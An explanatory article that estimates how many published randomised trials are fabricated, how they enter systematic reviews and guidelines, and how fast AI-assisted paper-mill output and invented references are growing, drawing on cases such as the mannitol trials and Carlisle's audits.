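# Forecasting how AI-fabricated studies will contaminate medical systematic reviews and meta-analyses

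## How a false trial reaches a treatment guideline

Doctors choose treatments largely on the evidence of randomised trials, but few read the individual trials. Researchers collect the trials on a question, judge them and average their results, and committees turn the averages into recommendations. Some of those trials never took place, and others report altered data. Generative AI can now draft a plausible trial report on request. It therefore matters how many false trials already pass through this process, how many more AI will add, and how far they shift the advice patients get.

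### From patients to recommendations

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance. On average, each group then starts with the same prognosis, so a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the treatment (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*).

A systematic review finds and appraises all the research on one question by a stated method. Cochrane, a global network of researchers, clinicians and patient advocates, produces some of the most influential ones. According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Cochrane's handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), a full review often takes more than two years, and reviews of treatments rely mainly on randomised trials. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several trials into one pooled estimate. More precise trials,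 mostly the large ones, count for more in that estimate.

*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines clinical guidelines as "statements that include recommendations intended to optimize patient care", based on systematic reviews and a weighing of benefits and harms. The World Health Organization, for instance, drew on dozens of Cochrane reviews for its guidance on breastfeeding and malaria and for its list of essential medicines.

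### The mannitol trials

Mannitol is a drug that reduces swelling in an injured brain. Between 2001 and 2004 the neurosurgeon Julio Cruz, with co-authors in Italy and Japan, published three trials in which a high dose of mannitol saved far more head-injured patients than the usual dose did. *Mannitol for acute traumatic brain injury* (Roberts, Schierhout and Wakai, 2003), a Cochrane review, pooled the first two. In the pooled results, patients on the high dose died at 55% of the rate of patients on the usual dose (relative risk 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.84). The reviewers noted a flaw in both reports, which did not describe how the investigators had hidden the next assignment from the staff who enrolled patients. Without that safeguard, staff could have steered the healthier patients to the high dose. The reviewers still concluded that the high dose "appears to be preferable".

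*Mannitol in Head Injury*, a page from the organisers of CRASH-2, a trial in injured patients, contains the correspondence that followed. In May 2006 a Colombian doctor, Jorge Mejia, wrote to Ian Roberts, the review's lead author and the editor of the Cochrane group behind it. Brazilian physicians at a meeting had told Mejia, off the record, that the 2004 paper was a fake because Cruz had no patients in Brazil. Roberts wrote to the co-authors, none of whom had supplied any patients. One had first heard of each paper when Cruz rang to say a journal had accepted it, and another called his own role "philosophical". The three reports named no hospital, city or country. The Federal University of São Paulo, which Cruz had given as an affiliation, replied that it had never employed him. Cruz had died about a year before the inquiry began, so nobody could ask him.

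The editor of the *Journal of Neurosurgery* told Roberts that he had thought Cruz fabricated the data in the 2004 paper. He had published it anyway, hoping that others would repeat the work. "I wouldn't trust the data," he added. Nobody proved fabrication, but the Cochrane group removed all three trials from the review because it could not confirm that they were valid.

That correspondence stops at the review, but Xu and colleagues traced a clearer case of the last step, into a guideline. A 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery had pooled eight trials to see whether one of the drugs, droperidol, made patients dizzy. Journals retracted all eight, leaving no evidence on the question. Retraction does not show that a trial was invented, but it does mean that the journal no longer stands behind it. The Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia used the same review in a 2014 guideline, describing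 the safety of these drugs as "well established" and citing "valid meta-analyses" as the reason. False trials can also reach guidelines directly or by shaping the design of later trials, but Xu and colleagues think the route through reviews may be the most important.

### Why reviewers take the report on trust

According to Roberts and Ker (2016), writing in *Cochrane*, Cochrane set out from the start to find and include every trial for a sound reason. Journals tend to publish some results and not others, so a review that misses trials will be biased. But the same search also picks up reports of trials that were not randomised or did not happen. Cochrane groups also had no financial reason to exclude a trial, because the UK's National Institute for Health Research funded them in proportion to the reviews they published and the trials those reviews included.

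Checking was also rare. Roberts and Ker cite a survey in which 38% of review authors had no contact with the original researchers, and only 3% had checked that an ethics committee approved the studies. They regard that check as one of the few independent ways to confirm that a trial took place, though even it can fail. Meanwhile, the number of trials listed in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, grew from 823 for 1993 to 9,673 for 2015.

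Reviewers appraise each trial for bias, but Cochrane's current tool, RoB 2, has no question about whether the patients existed. It covers five sources of bias: faulty randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing outcome data, biased measurement, and selective reporting of the most favourable result. Reviewers answer set questions about each, relying heavily on the published report, and an algorithm turns the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

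Someone who invents a trial can write that a computer generated the allocation sequence, a pharmacist concealed it, patients and staff were blinded, and every patient completed follow-up. Each claim is easy to make up and improves the trial's risk-of-bias rating. An honest trial in which a tenth of the patients moved away and a nurse guessed the allocation will score worse. One question in the assessment covers baseline differences between the groups, which a clumsy fabricator may get wrong. But a reviewer who notices the problem will probably record the trial as badly randomised and not investigate further.

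Reviewers also usually keep a badly rated trial in the pooled analysis, though its rating feeds into GRADE, a scale for how certain a body of evidence is. In 2021 Mario Cruciani and co-workers reviewed ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. They rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low, partly because of the risk of bias in most of the trials, including a large Egyptian one by Elgazzar and co-workers. They did not know that a preprint server had withdrawn that trial in July, the month before they submitted, over plagiarism and anomalies in its data. When Cruciani, Pati and colleagues removed it in *Correction* (2021), the mortality benefit among severely ill patients was no longer statistically significant, with an interval for the difference of −0.30 to 0.02. They maintained that their conclusions barely changed, which is fair, since they had been cautious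 from the start. But a reader who looked only at the original result for severe patients would have seen a mortality benefit.

Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *INSPECT-SR* that risk-of-bias tools were not designed to detect false trials and do not appear to detect them. They propose a separate checklist for assessing trustworthiness.

### Four problems that people call contamination

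News about AI and the medical literature tends to run together several things that have very different effects on a meta-analysis.

In a wholly invented trial, the author makes up the patients, their recruitment, the treatment and the outcomes, and perhaps the hospital as well. In a trial with altered data, the patients are real but somebody changed the numbers, for example by deleting deaths or by copying blocks of records to make the sample larger. Altered data can be harder to catch, because the ethics approval, the registration and the staff all check out. In a meta-analysis, both kinds of trial contribute false numbers, which the software weights exactly as it would weight true ones.

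Both belong to a wider class that Cochrane calls problematic studies, whose data or findings raise serious doubts about their trustworthiness. *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* also includes studies with serious honest errors, such as a coding mistake that swaps the drug and placebo groups. A review team will want to exclude the trial whatever the cause, but a forecaster has to separate fabrication from error, because AI makes deliberate fabrication easier and has no obvious effect on how often statisticians swap labels.

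AI-invented references are a separate problem from fabricated studies. Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist, and authors who don't check the citations let them through. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and co-workers audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for such references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had one in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million verified references, or about one reference in 24,000.

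A phantom reference has no results attached, so a reviewer who looks for the paper finds nothing to pool. The paper that cites it may still report a real trial. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that some invented citations could count as misconduct, but concedes that a citation is not in itself data. The exception is when someone has a chatbot write a review and it supplies a non-existent trial with an effect size, which puts invented data into the review without the trial ever having passed through a journal.

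Formulaic papers appear to be the most common of the four types. The author takes an open health dataset, picks an exposure and a disease, and reports an association between them, using AI for much of the work. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) summarises a study by Matt Spick and co-workers, who compared publication counts with the trend before 2023. Nine datasets had about 11,577 more papers in 2025 than expected from that trend, roughly half of all papers on those datasets that year. The patient records are real, but the findings are unreliable because researchers test many pairings and publish the ones that look significant.

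Such a study does not randomise participants, so it does not qualify for a meta-analysis of randomised trials. It can still enter reviews that accept observational studies, as Cochrane reviews do for rare side effects, among other things. One of the nine datasets is the FDA's database of reported side effects.

Only invented trials and altered data put false numbers into a meta-analysis of randomised trials. Phantom references and formulaic papers are useful indicators because researchers can count them by machine, while a good fake trial is designed to escape detection. But they are indirect indicators. Publishers could stop nearly all phantom references with an automatic lookup, and the number of fake trials would not change.

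### What a forecaster has to estimate

Five quantities describe the path from a fabricator's desk to a changed result:

- Supply is the number of false trials that journals publish in a year.
- The inclusion rate is the share of those trials that reviewers ever pool in a meta-analysis. Many will never get there, because no review covers the question or because the report lacks usable numbers.
- The lag is the time from a trial's publication to its first use in a meta-analysis. Since reviews themselves take years, the contamination visible today reflects the supply of some years ago.
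- The catch rate is the share of false trials that screening removes before anyone pools them.
- The share of results changed is the proportion of contaminated meta-analyses that come out differently without the false trials. "Differently" needs pinning down. The effect may switch direction, cross the threshold of statistical significance, or merely shrink, and each criterion gives a different share.

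The forecast formula essentially multiplies these quantities, with a delay. An inclusion rate measured from past reviews already reflects the little screening those reviewers did. The catch rate should therefore cover only additional screening, or the forecast will count the same screening twice.

### Why retractions are a poor count

The obvious data to use here are retractions, in which journals formally withdraw published papers. Xu and colleagues found 1,330 retracted randomised trials in the Retraction Watch database up to November 2024. This is a rough lower bound on the number of false trials, since about 29% of the retractions had no data problem on record.

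This figure is a minimum because a false trial is retracted only if somebody notices it, complains, and finds an editor willing to act. Journals started 85% of these retractions and trial authors only 9%. The process stalled with the mannitol papers. One co-author offered to retract them, then wrote three days later that he had no right to. In October 2006 all three co-authors declared that only Cruz, who had died, could withdraw the work. The editor of *Neurosurgery*, which had printed two of the papers, had not answered Roberts's letter when the Cochrane group put the correspondence online. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, criticised the editors but could take no action against journals that were not members.

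Retractions also come late. Among the 1,330 trials, the median time from publication to retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter took about seven and a half years or longer. These figures understate the delay because they leave out false trials that no journal has retracted. For recent years, they also include only the quick retractions, since the slow ones have not happened yet.

Xu and colleagues identified 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one retracted trial. Of these, 324 came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so the reviewers could have found the retraction by searching the retraction database. The other 523 came out before any of their trials had been retracted, so searching the database would not have helped.

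When a trial is retracted late, reviews that include it are already in use and need correcting, but most of the affected reviews carried no correction. Cochrane now matches retraction data against its register of trials and attaches a warning note to each affected review. Its policy is to remove a retracted trial only as part of a full update, with a new search and new analyses. It also acknowledges that its published reviews may include problematic studies that no journal has retracted.

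## Estimating how many published trials are already false

Journals have retracted only about 0.04% of biomedical studies, according to an opinion piece in the BMJ. People who look for false trials estimate much higher rates, from about 2% to 45%. Much of the variation depends on whether they could see the patient data and what they counted as untrustworthy.

### One journal's submissions

Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, checked 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal, made the judgements himself. For 153 trials he obtained individual participant data, in spreadsheets with a row for each patient. He found false data in 67 of these trials (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without spreadsheets (2%).

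Carlisle defined false data as copied tables or figures, duplicated blocks of a spreadsheet, impossible values and wrong calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if it had so much false data that he thought a journal would have retracted it. He found 40 zombies among the 153 trials with spreadsheets (26%) and 3 among the rest (1%). The zombie category is the closest to a false trial, but it is slightly wider, because Carlisle included trials whose authors had been incompetent as well as those whose authors had lied.

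The 2% shows how little a reader can detect from a manuscript alone. A typical paper reports averages for about five baseline characteristics, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Of the three zombie trials Carlisle identified without a spreadsheet, he caught one because all 32 of the rates it reported had even numerators. In 2017 he had run a statistical test on the baseline figures of 5,087 published trials from eight journals. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that just over 80 of them, about 1.6%, had extreme results, close to the rate he later found without spreadsheets.

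He also missed problems when he had the data. In one trial he noticed repeated sequences of numbers only at the fourth revision, and the authors then said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. The journal published another trial, with 536 patients, before asking for its spreadsheet. He found copied segments when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight.

### Which trials he opened

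The 44% applies to the trials whose spreadsheets Carlisle opened, which were not a random sample. Until spring 2019 he asked for spreadsheets only when something looked wrong, as it did in 16 of 314 trials. After that, the journal asked for them at submission from seven countries that sent it many trials: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. It also asked for them for any trial it had provisionally accepted, according to Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*.

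People often repeat the number without this qualification. *Flawed medical studies can end up in doctors' advice* (Mousa, Mol and Teede) gives 44% as the share of all trials submitted to the journal, but Carlisle's figure for all submissions was 14%.

The last year of the study gives the best estimate, because the journal obtained spreadsheets for far more trials, 137 of the 212 it received. Carlisle judged 35 of the 137 to be zombies, which is 17% of the year's submissions even if every trial without a spreadsheet was sound. His country table allows a closer estimate. Among trials with spreadsheets, 34 of 108 from the seven countries were zombies (31%), compared with 1 of 29 from everywhere else (3%). Another 11 of those 29 had some false data that he did not consider fatal. Applying the two rates to the 75 trials without spreadsheets adds about eight zombies, for a total of 43 in 212 (20%).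 The 3% may be too low, since most of those 29 trials had probably already been provisionally accepted.

All of these figures rest on one person's judgement. Carlisle asked whether he had magnified any bias he had against submissions from China and Egypt, and said he trusted authors less once they had sent him a zombie trial. Bramley and colleagues re-examined 209 trials from the last year of his sample and classed 35 (17%) as "problematic", or bad enough to retract. This does not replicate his result, because they worked from the journal's original investigations and did not have the patient data.

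They did show how ordinary the problematic trials looked. Public registries listed 94% of them, compared with 93% of the others, partly because the journal considered only registered trials. All 35 came from a single centre, none had more than 500 patients, and they tended to have fewer authors than the others.

A forecast needs the share of zombies among published trials. Carlisle's share among submissions is a usable guide to it, at least for this field, because his rejections did not keep the zombies out of print. When he wrote, 15 of the 43 had already been published. By 2023 most had, sometimes with different data, according to *Medicine is plagued by untrustworthy clinical trials* (Van Noorden, 2023), a report in *Nature*.

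### Scaling up, and what the experts think

John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who studies the reliability of research, extended Carlisle's rates to the rest of medicine in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (2020). For each of the seven countries, he multiplied the share of spreadsheets with false data by the number of trials from that country in the World Health Organization's registry. This gave almost 90,000 false trials, including some 50,000 zombies. (The same multiplication with the zombie counts in Carlisle's country table gives closer to 70,000 zombies.) Assuming that most trials from these countries were never registered, he raised the totals to 200,000–300,000 false trials and 100,000–200,000 zombies.

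These totals rest on very small samples. Iran accounts for about 20,000 of the 90,000, and its rate comes from four spreadsheets, three of which contained false data. Registry entries are also only plans for trials, and many never lead to a published report. Finally, there is no evidence that anaesthetic trials sent to one British journal resemble a country's trials in cancer or heart disease.

Ioannidis also gave a good reason to think that Carlisle's rates are too low. Most of the zombies had blatant faults, such as large blocks of data pasted across a spreadsheet, and a more careful fabricator would have escaped detection. But he pointed out that nobody had tested whether a second judge would agree with Carlisle, and that part of a spreadsheet can be spurious while the rest is valid.

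Van Noorden collected estimates from people who investigate suspect trials. The highest came from Ian Roberts, who had removed the mannitol trials from the Cochrane review. Roberts said that if you search for all the randomised trials on a topic, "about a third of the trials will be fabricated". His experience includes a 2016 review of 26 trials of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in women bleeding after childbirth. Some of the reports shared identical text, and several authors told him they had lost their records. But Roberts found these trials on topics where a large study had attracted small copycat studies, and he never sampled trials in general.

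Ben Mol, an obstetrician at Monash University who has alleged problems in at least 500 published trials, estimated that 20–30% of the trials in women's health reviews are suspect. He too has concentrated on places where he expects problems, particularly Egypt. Žarko Alfirević, a specialist in fetal medicine at Liverpool, told Van Noorden that many academics regard such statistics as scaremongering. Carlisle had expected about one trial in ten to be a zombie.

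Estimates for science as a whole are too broad to show how many trials are false. The data sleuth James Heathers averaged 12 studies and concluded that one paper in seven is at least partly fake, but he called his method "wildly nonsystematic" in Retraction Watch's *1 in 7 scientific papers is fake*. Adam Day, whose London company makes software for spotting fake papers, estimated that paper mills produced up to 2% of all papers in 2022 and nearer 3% in biology and medicine, according to an article carried by GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. Day's figure includes laboratory papers as well as trials, and it excludes papers by researchers who invent their own data.

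### Trials already inside reviews

Since 2023, several teams have re-examined trials that reviewers had already accepted. These samples are closer to what a forecaster needs, but the teams rarely had patient data and relied on checklists instead.

Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (2023), in *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, reassessed 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews of nutrition during and after pregnancy. Weeks applied a trustworthiness checklist and consulted Alfirevic on the harder cases. Initially 128 trials (34%) failed, three of them because a journal had already retracted the paper or published a warning about it. The team tried to contact the trialists for the other 125. They received replies for 43 and resolved their doubts about 35, leaving 93 trials (25%) to remove. The main reasons were a lack of advance registration and implausible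 conduct, such as publication within six months of the trial's end. No trial failed because of its results alone.

A lack of reply counted against a trial, so a retired author with a dead email address was treated the same as a fabricator. If the authors who didn't reply could have answered as well as those who did, about 26 of the 374 trials (7%) would have failed. That estimate is probably too low, because people who invented a trial have the least reason to reply.

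*Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues, 2026) assessed 206 trials from 23 reviews of COVID-19 drugs. It excluded 59 (29%), left 79 unresolved (38%), found that 11 were not randomised, and had no concerns about 57 (28%). Of the 59 exclusions, 51 were for missing or late registration and 8 for retraction. Late registration breaks an ethical rule and makes selective reporting easier, but it is weak evidence that the patients did not exist. Doubts about the plausibility of the results remained for 28 other trials. Adding the 8 retracted trials gives 36 (17% of the sample), though trials excluded over registration never reached the plausibility check.

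Judgments of whether a trial's results were plausible depended heavily on the reviewer's experience. In a study by Weibel and colleagues, beginners left 65 of 113 trials in doubt on this question, while more experienced reviewers left 18 of 126. Agreement between the two groups was barely better than chance.

The highest share comes from the international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition that often causes infertility. Mousa and colleagues describe how the guideline group identified 101 studies of infertility treatment and set 45 aside after a committee voted on their integrity. Only three authors answered the committee's questions. Mousa and colleagues acknowledge that the process may penalise authors who do not reply and trials from before registration was common.

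Two smaller reviews show how easily a checklist can fail most trials. In *Intratympanic gentamicin for Ménière's disease*, a Cochrane review of an ear treatment, the reviewers had concerns about all but one of the included trials, mostly because the original reports left out details. In the fertility meta-analysis *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, the reviewers obtained patient data for eight trials and excluded one of them. All 14 trials with a full report but no patient data failed the checklist, largely over registration, sample size or the choice of main outcome. Carlisle had found far more problems in trials where he had data, but he had demanded spreadsheets from the trials he distrusted. In the fertility review, the researchers who shared data probably had the least to hide.

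### Correcting for an imperfect test

A flagged share mixes false trials that the check caught with genuine trials that it flagged by mistake. Two numbers are enough to separate them. Sensitivity is the share of false trials that the check flags, and specificity is the share of genuine trials that it passes. The flagged share is then

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

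and solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for medical tests.

In the pilot work for the INSPECT-SR checklist, assessors had some or serious concerns about 30 of 95 trials from Cochrane reviews, a flagged share of 0.316. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the true share of false trials is (0.316 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.116 / 0.6, or 19%. About 18 of the 95 trials would then be false, and the assessors would have flagged 15 of them. They would also have flagged 15 of the 77 genuine trials, so half of the 30 flags would be false alarms.

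| | Specificity 0.9 | Specificity 0.8 | Specificity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.8 | 31% | 19% | 3% |
| Sensitivity 0.6 | 43% | 29% | 5% |

The corrected share depends mostly on specificity, because genuine trials are the majority and even a small error rate among them produces many flags. Below a specificity of about 0.68, the formula gives a negative share because false alarms alone would have produced more than 30 flags. The small sample adds further uncertainty. The 95% interval for the flagged share runs from about 23% to 41%, so the corrected share ranges from 5% to 36% when sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8.

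Nobody has measured sensitivity or specificity directly, since that would take a set of trials already known to be genuine or false. The pregnancy reviews allow a rough estimate of specificity. If the only false alarms were the 35 trials cleared after their authors replied, Weeks's first pass correctly passed 246 of 281 genuine trials, a specificity of 0.88. If trials whose authors did not reply were genuine as often as those whose authors did, it passed 246 of about 348, or 0.71. Both estimates assume that the trials that passed were genuine and that the authors who replied told the truth. The INSPECT-SR assessors used a different list of checks, but 0.7 to 0.9 is a reasonable range to try.

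### A working range

A defensible estimate is that 5% to 20% of published randomised trials overall are false, with 10% as a working figure. The lower end comes from the most serious findings. The INSPECT-SR assessors had serious concerns about 6 of their 95 trials, journals had retracted 8 of the 206 COVID-19 trials, and the pregnancy figure falls to 7% under the generous assumption about silent authors. The upper end comes from the 20% estimated for a year of submissions to *Anaesthesia* and the 19% in the corrected example. Both figures count some honest blunders as well as fabrication, so the working figure is in the lower half of the range.

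*Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* gives a higher figure, arguing that at least 25% of the trials that inform clinical practice are untrustworthy. It cites the pregnancy reviews and the polycystic ovary guideline. Both counted unanswered letters against a trial and come from women's health, so 25% looks more like an upper limit for that field than a minimum for all of medicine. Supporting Roberts's figure of one third would require a check that rarely flags genuine trials, but the pregnancy reviews suggest that checklists flag quite a few of them.

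The share of false trials probably differs more between kinds of trial than between specialities. For small, single-centre trials in women's health and anaesthesia, 15–25% is reasonable. For COVID-19 drug trials, 5–20% is reasonable, with trials of cheap repurposed drugs probably near the top. An earlier Cochrane review of ivermectin excluded more than 40% of its trials, but again mostly because of registration problems. For large multicentre trials, a figure below 5% fits the limited evidence, since none of the 35 problematic trials at *Anaesthesia* had more than one centre. Ioannidis adds that companies seeking a drug licence cannot risk obvious errors in their data, although he thinks their trials can mislead in subtler ways.

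No comparable sample of trials with patient data exists for cancer or cardiology. Day suspects that paper mills are unusually active in cancer research, but that suspicion covers all kinds of papers, not just trials. A forecaster in either field should use the full 5–20% range for small trials and expect to revise it.

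## Measuring how fast the supply of fake papers grows

The range of 5% to 20% describes trials already in print, but a forecast also needs the rate at which journals add new false ones. Nobody can count new false trials directly, so researchers use proxies, such as papers that experts suspect or papers that fit a known pattern, and track how the count changes each year. They usually report the change as a doubling time. A count that grows by 5% a year doubles in about 15 years, and one that grows by 59% a year doubles in a year and a half.

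An incomplete count can still give the right doubling time. If investigators find one fake in a hundred every year, their count is far too low, but it doubles exactly as fast as the fakes do. The method fails when the share they find changes, because the two growth rates then add up:

1 / observed doubling time = 1 / true doubling time + 1 / doubling time of the share found

If the number of fakes doubles every six years and the share that investigators find doubles every two years, the number of fakes found will double every 1.5 years, since 1/6 + 1/2 = 1/1.5.

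### A list of 32,786 suspected papers

The best-known doubling time comes from Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*. They merged lists of articles that experts had linked to paper mills, businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell authorship on them. There were dozens of lists, according to a blog post by Richardson (2025). The experts had searched, by hand and with software, for content that articles in different journals should not share. After removing duplicates, the team had 32,786 articles, which they sorted by year of publication and compared with three other counts.

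| Articles counted | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill articles | 1.5 years |
| Retracted articles | 3.3 years |
| Articles with comments on PubPeer, a site where readers report problems | 3.6 years |
| All articles | 15 years |

Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected articles that the team could match to a large index of papers. The team expects that figure to eventually fall to around 25%, since suspected articles are increasing faster than retractions.

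The 1.5-year doubling time mostly describes growth before ChatGPT existed, because the team's chart extrapolates its trends from 2020 onwards. People sometimes quote it as a measure of AI's effect on science, but it is a poor one.

Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their list contains only fakes that somebody reported and probably underrepresents many fields and journals. The trend could be spurious if investigators worked harder in later years or turned to new fields. The team also allows that large-scale fraud may always have been common and that people have only now begun to find it. Richardson adds that there is still no standard definition of a paper mill.

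According to The New York Times (2025), the team's statistical model suggests that there may be 100 times as many paper-mill products as they have identified. Investigators would then be finding about 1% of them. The first reports of paper mills date only from the 2010s, so the share found 13 years earlier could easily have been a hundred times smaller. If so, that share has doubled every two years, and by the formula above the true doubling time for paper-mill products would be six years instead of 1.5.

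The same study also tracked the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a business that guarantees its customers publication in the journals it lists. Archived copies of its website listed 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024, a doubling about every 2.4 years. Most of that growth came early, with the list reaching 70 by 2021, and more journals may not mean proportionally more papers. But better detection can't easily explain the growth, because the count comes from ARDA's own website and doesn't depend on investigators.

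### Applying one test to every year

Researchers can avoid the problem of detection effort by applying the same test to old and new papers. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) did this for cancer in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*. They trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paper-mill articles from their titles and abstracts. The examples of fakes were 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database tags as paper-mill products. For comparison, they chose the same number of presumably genuine papers from Scandinavian and Finnish institutions, highly cited Taiwanese research and four leading journals, including *Cell*.

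They then tested the model on 6,194 papers it had not seen. Image experts had linked half of them to paper mills, and the model flagged 87% of these. It wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine papers. In a smaller test on papers from the same sources as the training data, it wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine ones. If a tenth of cancer papers come from mills, about 30% of the papers the model flags would be genuine at the 4% error rate, and under 10% at the 1% rate.

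Scancar and colleagues ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 261,245 (9.9%). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% by the early 2020s, when the model flagged 26,457 of 171,656 papers in a single year. The yearly number of flagged papers peaked in 2022.

At face value, a rise from 1% to 15% over 20 years means that the share doubled about every five years. If cancer research grew at the same pace as all research, the number of flagged papers doubled about every four years. That is much slower than doubling every 1.5 years, but four years is probably an overestimate. The test flags 1% of genuine papers by mistake, so nearly all the flags from the early 2000s may be false alarms. If we apply the previous section's correction for an imperfect test, using the error rates from the larger test, the 1% becomes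 about 0.15% and the 15% becomes about 17%. The number of fakes would then have doubled every two and a half years. A tiny change in the assumed error rate changes the starting share a lot, so these data support only a range of two and a half to four years.

The kinds of fake paper the model misses also change over time. It was trained on retracted papers mostly from 2013 to 2023, so it may miss the templates that earlier mills used, which would exaggerate the growth. After 2022 it probably understates growth instead. Scancar and colleagues offer three explanations for the flattening: publishers acted against the mills, mills changed their templates once generative AI arrived, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers. If a chatbot writes each abstract afresh, there may be no template to recognise, so the flattening is poor evidence that mills have stopped growing.

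The choice of genuine papers is the weakest part of the study, because the tests included very little ordinary work from Chinese hospitals and so gave the model few chances to flag such work by mistake. The model flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues argue that it has not simply learned to recognise how Chinese authors write, because Chinese first authors account for 90% of the fakes it missed. But the missed fakes don't show how often the model flags genuine Chinese papers. Chinese output has grown quickly, so false alarms among genuine Chinese papers would look like growth in fakes.

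### Two counts that follow the spread of AI

The formulaic papers described earlier provide more recent data. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that linked one factor to one health condition using NHANES, a US survey that interviews and examines around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. They found about 4 a year between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. If papers kept appearing at the same rate for the rest of 2024, the yearly number rose more than sevenfold in two years, doubling about every eight months.

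The authors' affiliations also changed. Up to 2020, 2 of the 25 papers had a primary affiliation in China, compared with 292 of 316 from 2021 on. Suchak and colleagues suggest that small groups may be producing very large numbers of papers.

The eight-month doubling time is an extreme figure that comes from a narrow search and a tiny starting count. In a follow-up, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) counted NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same condition in essentially the same population as another paper. They found 3 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the total number of NHANES papers only doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. Twice as many papers on the same set of topics would produce about four times as many accidental pairs, so the 17-fold rise is well beyond what growth alone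 would explain. For the wider literature on the dataset, a doubling time of two years is the safer figure, though it includes honest work.

Both teams link the growth to AI mainly because of when it happened. Free software that automatically downloads NHANES data also made these papers easier to write.

The audit of invented references by Topaz and co-workers tracks AI use more closely. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports a rate of about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, with a steep climb beginning in mid-2024. CIDRAP gives 51.3 per 10,000 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Measured from the end of 2023, the rate doubled about every six or seven months, although the last increase was small and covered an incomplete period. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, which became widely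 available in late 2022 and 2023, because Topaz's team put the usual gap between submission and publication at 100 to 200 days. The team also says that more paper-mill activity and changes in which journals the database indexes may have contributed.

This audit illustrates why a fixed test works better than a count of official actions. The same software checked every month's papers, and 91% of the references it flagged were invented. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so a count of corrections and retractions would have missed nearly all of them.

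It still measures how quickly authors took up a tool and how carelessly some used it. It also gives forecasters a sense of how fast habits in medical publishing can change, with about a year and a half between a product launch and a visible rise in the literature.

### Why trials may grow more slowly

Very few of the papers in these counts are trials. Scancar and colleagues excluded papers that PubMed classifies as clinical trials, because they expect mills to use different templates for different article types. The reference audit covered every type of paper, and the rate was highest in review articles.

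Cancer is also an unusual field, with the highest retraction rate of 18 disease categories. According to *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic*, journals retracted 13.1 of every 10,000 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2022, against 6.0 for PubMed as a whole. Within cancer research, the classifier flagged more than 10% of papers in laboratory biology and in research on developing or evaluating treatments, but less than 2% in epidemiology and supportive care.

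Differences can be just as large between neighbouring topics. Richardson and colleagues compared six areas of RNA biology, using corrections as a control for how closely people read the papers. Correction rates were similar in all six, between 1.5% and 2.5%, but retraction rates were about 0.1% for the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 and as high as around 4% for microRNAs in cancer. Paper mills seem to pick particular topics, so a growth rate from one topic is weak evidence about growth in another.

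Trials seem less attractive for paper mills to fake. Inventing a cell experiment takes some images and a list of reagents, while inventing a trial means naming a hospital, an ethics committee and usually a registration number. In fertility research, *Surveillance of clinical research integrity in medically assisted reproduction* found that journals had retracted 0.20% of randomised trials (93 of 45,616), compared with 0.47% of all records. The lower rate could mean that mills produce fewer trials, but it could also mean that false trials are harder to catch. There is reason to think they are, because software can match a copied image across thousands of papers, whereas a trial report mostly consists of tables of averages, and Carlisle found hardly any false data when he had only the manuscript.

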